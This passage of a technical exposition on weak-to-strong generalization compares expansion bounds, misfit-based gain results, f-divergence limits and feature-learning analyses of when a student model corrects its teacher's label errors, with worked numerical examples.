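In the example, that is 0.16, and counting reviews gives the same number. A student that is right about all 800 correctly labelled reviews must also be right about at least 80 per cent of the 200 mislabelled ones, so it disagrees with the labels on at least 160 of the 1,000 reviews. It could avoid some of these corrections by making new mistakes, but each new mistake adds one disagreement and removes the need for only 0.2 of a correction.

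Inconsistency lowers the minimum to cα(1 − Rᵢ(f)/(1 − α)), as long as the set of correct and consistent predictions stays large enough to expand. If the student is inconsistent on 5 per cent of the reviews, the minimum falls from 0.16 to 0.15.

Theorem B.1 also no longer proves correction when the weak error exceeds an upper limit. For a perfectly consistent student, setting the theorem's bound equal to α gives a limit of 2c′α(1 − α). The table shows all three values for α = 0.2.

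| Relative expansion factor | Minimum from Theorem B.1 alone | Higher minimum, cα | Correction proved below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The student that copied the 60 forum reviews has a weak error of 0.14. Someone who had assumed c = 0.8 could tell from this that something was wrong. Someone who checked only the minimum of 0.13 from Theorem B.1 could not, because 0.14 is above it.

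A weak error above the minimum is not evidence of correction. In the film-review experiment, the measured factors imply a minimum of about 0.09 for negative reviews and 0.16 for positive ones, if we ignore inconsistency. The students' weak errors were above these minimums, at 0.12 and 0.29, but Lang and colleagues report correction only for negative reviews.

### Why a low loss can be a bad sign

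A student can't correct a mistake in its labels without disagreeing with the label, so the usual rule that a lower loss means better training may not hold. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's weak error is 0.05, the student's true error is at least 0.15, however good the data are. If the student is also perfectly consistent, the expansion factor can't be more than 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

A weak error below the minimum means that an assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one. The data may expand less than assumed, the student may be flexible enough to separate mislabelled inputs from their neighbours, or the teacher may be more accurate than assumed. A student of a perfect teacher should have a weak error of zero, so a low weak error is a warning only if there is reason to think the teacher makes mistakes.

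The minimum applies to the population, so training loss is a poor test. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that, in its model, a student can fit all its training pseudolabels, including the wrong ones, and still make almost no errors on new inputs. On new inputs, that student disagrees with the teacher about as often as the teacher is wrong. Measuring the weak error on covered inputs set aside before training is therefore a better test.

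Choosing the student with the lowest weak error on this held-out set can still be a mistake, because below the minimum, that student is the one that has kept most of the teacher's errors.

### What a user can measure without correct labels

Coverage, overall weak error and consistency can all be measured without correct labels. Measuring the overall weak error requires only the teacher's and student's predictions on held-out inputs, and measuring consistency requires only the student's predictions on pairs of neighbours.

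A search for inconsistent inputs can miss some of them, which makes the calculated minimum weak error too high. A student's results may then seem to contradict the expansion assumption when the actual cause is the inconsistency that the search missed.

The theorems also apply to each class separately, but measuring the weak error within a class requires knowing which inputs belong to it. Without that information, one can check the overall weak error instead. If the expansion factor is at least c in every class, a perfectly consistent student's overall weak error must be at least c times the teacher's overall error on covered inputs. For example, if the teacher's errors are 0.11 and 0.33 in two equally common classes and c = 0.5, the overall minimum is 0.11. A student could meet this minimum while falling below the minimum for one class.

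Measuring the teacher's error by class, the separation of the classes and the number of correctly labelled neighbours requires correct labels, and even a fair-sized labelled sample leaves some uncertainty. If 40 of 200 labelled negative reviews have wrong pseudolabels, the estimate of α is 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.028. For c = 0.8, the estimated minimum is 0.16 with a standard error of about 0.023, so an observed weak error of 0.14 could easily fall below it by chance.

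Evaluating the student on those 200 labelled reviews would be more informative, so the minimum is most useful when the user knows only the teacher's error rate, perhaps from an evaluation on data they can't see.

### Improvement measured by misfit

A student can improve on its teacher even when these checks fail, because improvement can have causes other than neighbourhoods. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies the prediction of real numbers and measures error as the average squared difference. It calls the student's error on the teacher's labels the *misfit*.

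Their student keeps a fixed pretrained representation and learns a function on top of it. The set of available functions must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Linear functions have this property. If the set contains the correct function and training finds the function closest to the teacher's, Theorem 1 states that

student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − misfit.

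In the proof, training projects the teacher's function onto the convex set, which contains the correct function. The lines from the projected point to the teacher's function and to the correct function therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

Suppose the correct function is x₁, and the teacher predicts 1.3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. The teacher's error is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. A linear student whose representation contains only x₁ learns 1.3x₁. Its misfit is 0.25 and its true error is 0.09, so the gain is 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25, which equals the misfit. The student keeps the teacher's error in x₁ but drops the error in x₂ because it can't represent x₂.

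The misfit result covers numerical targets, such as the solubility of a molecule, where neighbours can have different correct values, and it doesn't require mislabelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours. Expansion covers deep classifiers whose available functions don't form a convex set. It can also bound the error on inputs that the teacher skips, whereas the misfit result concerns the distribution from which the teacher's labelled inputs come.

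The equation does not hold for ordinary classification error. With two classes, the gain equals the weak error minus twice the rate of new mistakes, so any new mistakes by the student make the gain smaller than the weak error. On covered negative reviews, the reported errors imply a gain of about 0.07, compared with a weak error of 0.12.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classifiers that output probabilities. They measure error with cross-entropy, which penalises giving the correct class a low probability. The student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own predictions to the teacher's, the reverse of the usual direction. Because an ordinary set of logistic classifiers isn't convex, they average the outputs of k classifiers, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.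 A lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee more correct labels, because a student can become less confident in its wrong answers without changing any of them.

Charikar and colleagues also tested their result on molecular properties. The student used a large pretrained network, and the teachers were much smaller networks of eight sizes. On one dataset, they ranked the students by the teacher's error minus the misfit. The top-ranked student had the lowest true error, but the rest of the ranking was only roughly right. All eight students had true errors above the predicted limit, by about 0.04 to 0.17. A second theorem allows for such differences by adding terms for a finite sample and for a student that cannot represent the correct function exactly.

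A large misfit does not always mean that the student is more accurate than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, giving the teacher the better representation, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same happened when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. Misfit therefore predicts a gain only if there is another reason to believe the student can represent the task well.

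### Limits from f-divergence

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, make much weaker assumptions and reach a correspondingly weaker conclusion. An f-divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, calculated from the ratio of their probabilities. Kullback–Leibler divergence is one example. Write D(g, h) for the average divergence between the predictions of models g and h. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

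| D(student, truth) − D(teacher, truth) | = O( √D(student, teacher) ).

The student's performance can differ from the teacher's by at most the order of the square root of their disagreement. If training drives the disagreement to zero, the student is no better than the teacher. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping or other limits on how closely the student fits the pseudolabels.

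For ordinary error rates, the student's true error differs from the teacher's by at most the weak error. With a teacher error of 0.20 and a weak error of 0.05, the student's true error lies between 0.15 and 0.25. This bound holds whether the student is better or worse than the teacher, so a large weak error allows for improvement but does not prove it.

The theorem covers cases that the expansion bounds exclude, such as a teacher that is wrong about most of a class, a student that copies the teacher, or a student that is inconsistent almost everywhere. Unlike the theorem, expansion links mistakes to correct pseudolabels, so it can be used to prove that the student disagrees with the teacher mostly where the teacher is wrong. Expansion also applies to uncovered inputs, where the teacher makes no prediction to compare with the student's.

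In experiments, Yao and colleagues found that two losses containing a reversed Kullback–Leibler term consistently outperformed cross-entropy. As they corrupted more of the weak labels, a loss based on the Hellinger distance did best when between 10 and 40 per cent were corrupted. These results may help in choosing a loss, but they don't follow from Theorem 4.1, because it places the same kind of limit on every loss in the family.

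### Learning hard features from easy ones

Unlike these two theories, *From Linear to Nonlinear* follows training step by step. Its teacher is linear and its student has two layers, and both process each input as separate patches. In each input, two patches contain signals that depend on the correct label, and a third contains random noise. Some signals are easy to learn. The hard ones can appear with either sign, so a linear teacher can't use them and is wrong half the time on inputs with only hard signals.

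Inputs with both an easy and a hard signal make it possible for the student to outperform the teacher. The teacher labels them correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn from those labels what the hard signal means. The student can then correctly label inputs that have only the hard signal.

Whether this happens depends on the amount of pseudolabelled data and on when training stops. With little data, the student mostly memorises the noise in each input. Even so, it learns enough about the hard signals to be nearly perfect on new inputs if the sample is above a certain size. Below a similar threshold, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs that have only hard signals. With abundant data, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise, and if training stops at the right moment, it predicts the correct label for every training input, even those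 with wrong pseudolabels.

In a simulation of this setting, the teacher was 85 per cent accurate. A student trained on 75 pseudolabelled inputs was about as accurate as the teacher, and one trained on 2,000 was more accurate. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fitted more of the pseudolabels. The early success has been proved in theory, but the later decline has only been observed in experiments.

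A test on altered pictures of handwritten digits gave a similar but less clear pattern. The teachers were about 86 per cent accurate. The students averaged 84.6 per cent with 500 pseudolabelled images, 88.5 per cent with 1,500 and 86.6 per cent with 2,500. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1.2 and 4 percentage points, so the rise and fall could partly be due to chance.

This analysis can cover questions that the expansion bounds leave open, such as how many pseudolabels are enough and whether gradient descent will find a good student. It doesn't require a neighbourhood or a measurement of consistency, but it assumes a particular data distribution and two particular architectures. The expansion bounds don't need these assumptions, so they can apply to film reviews, to a rule that abstains, or to a pretrained network whose training nobody can analyse in this detail.

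### Errors that come from a small sample

A teacher may also be wrong because its training sample was small, so that another sample would have led to different mistakes. This part of the error is called variance. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that, in a simple regression model, a suitable student can always achieve a better scaling law than its teacher if nearly all of the teacher's error is variance. This means that the student's error falls faster as the amount of data grows.

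Oliveira and Paquette find that whether the student improves on its teacher in such models depends on when training stops and on the function to be learned, and they identify conditions under which it doesn't improve at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that most existing explanations give the student some advantage over its teacher, such as greater capacity, stronger regularisation or earlier stopping.

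An observed improvement is therefore weak evidence for expansion. To test whether neighbourhoods are responsible, one could train the student twice. The first run would leave out the correctly pseudolabelled neighbours of some of the teacher's mistakes, and the second would leave out the same number of unrelated inputs with correct pseudolabels. If neighbourhoods matter, the student should correct fewer of those mistakes in the first run. This test requires true labels, and it may understate the effect because the student can also learn from similar inputs that remain in the training set.
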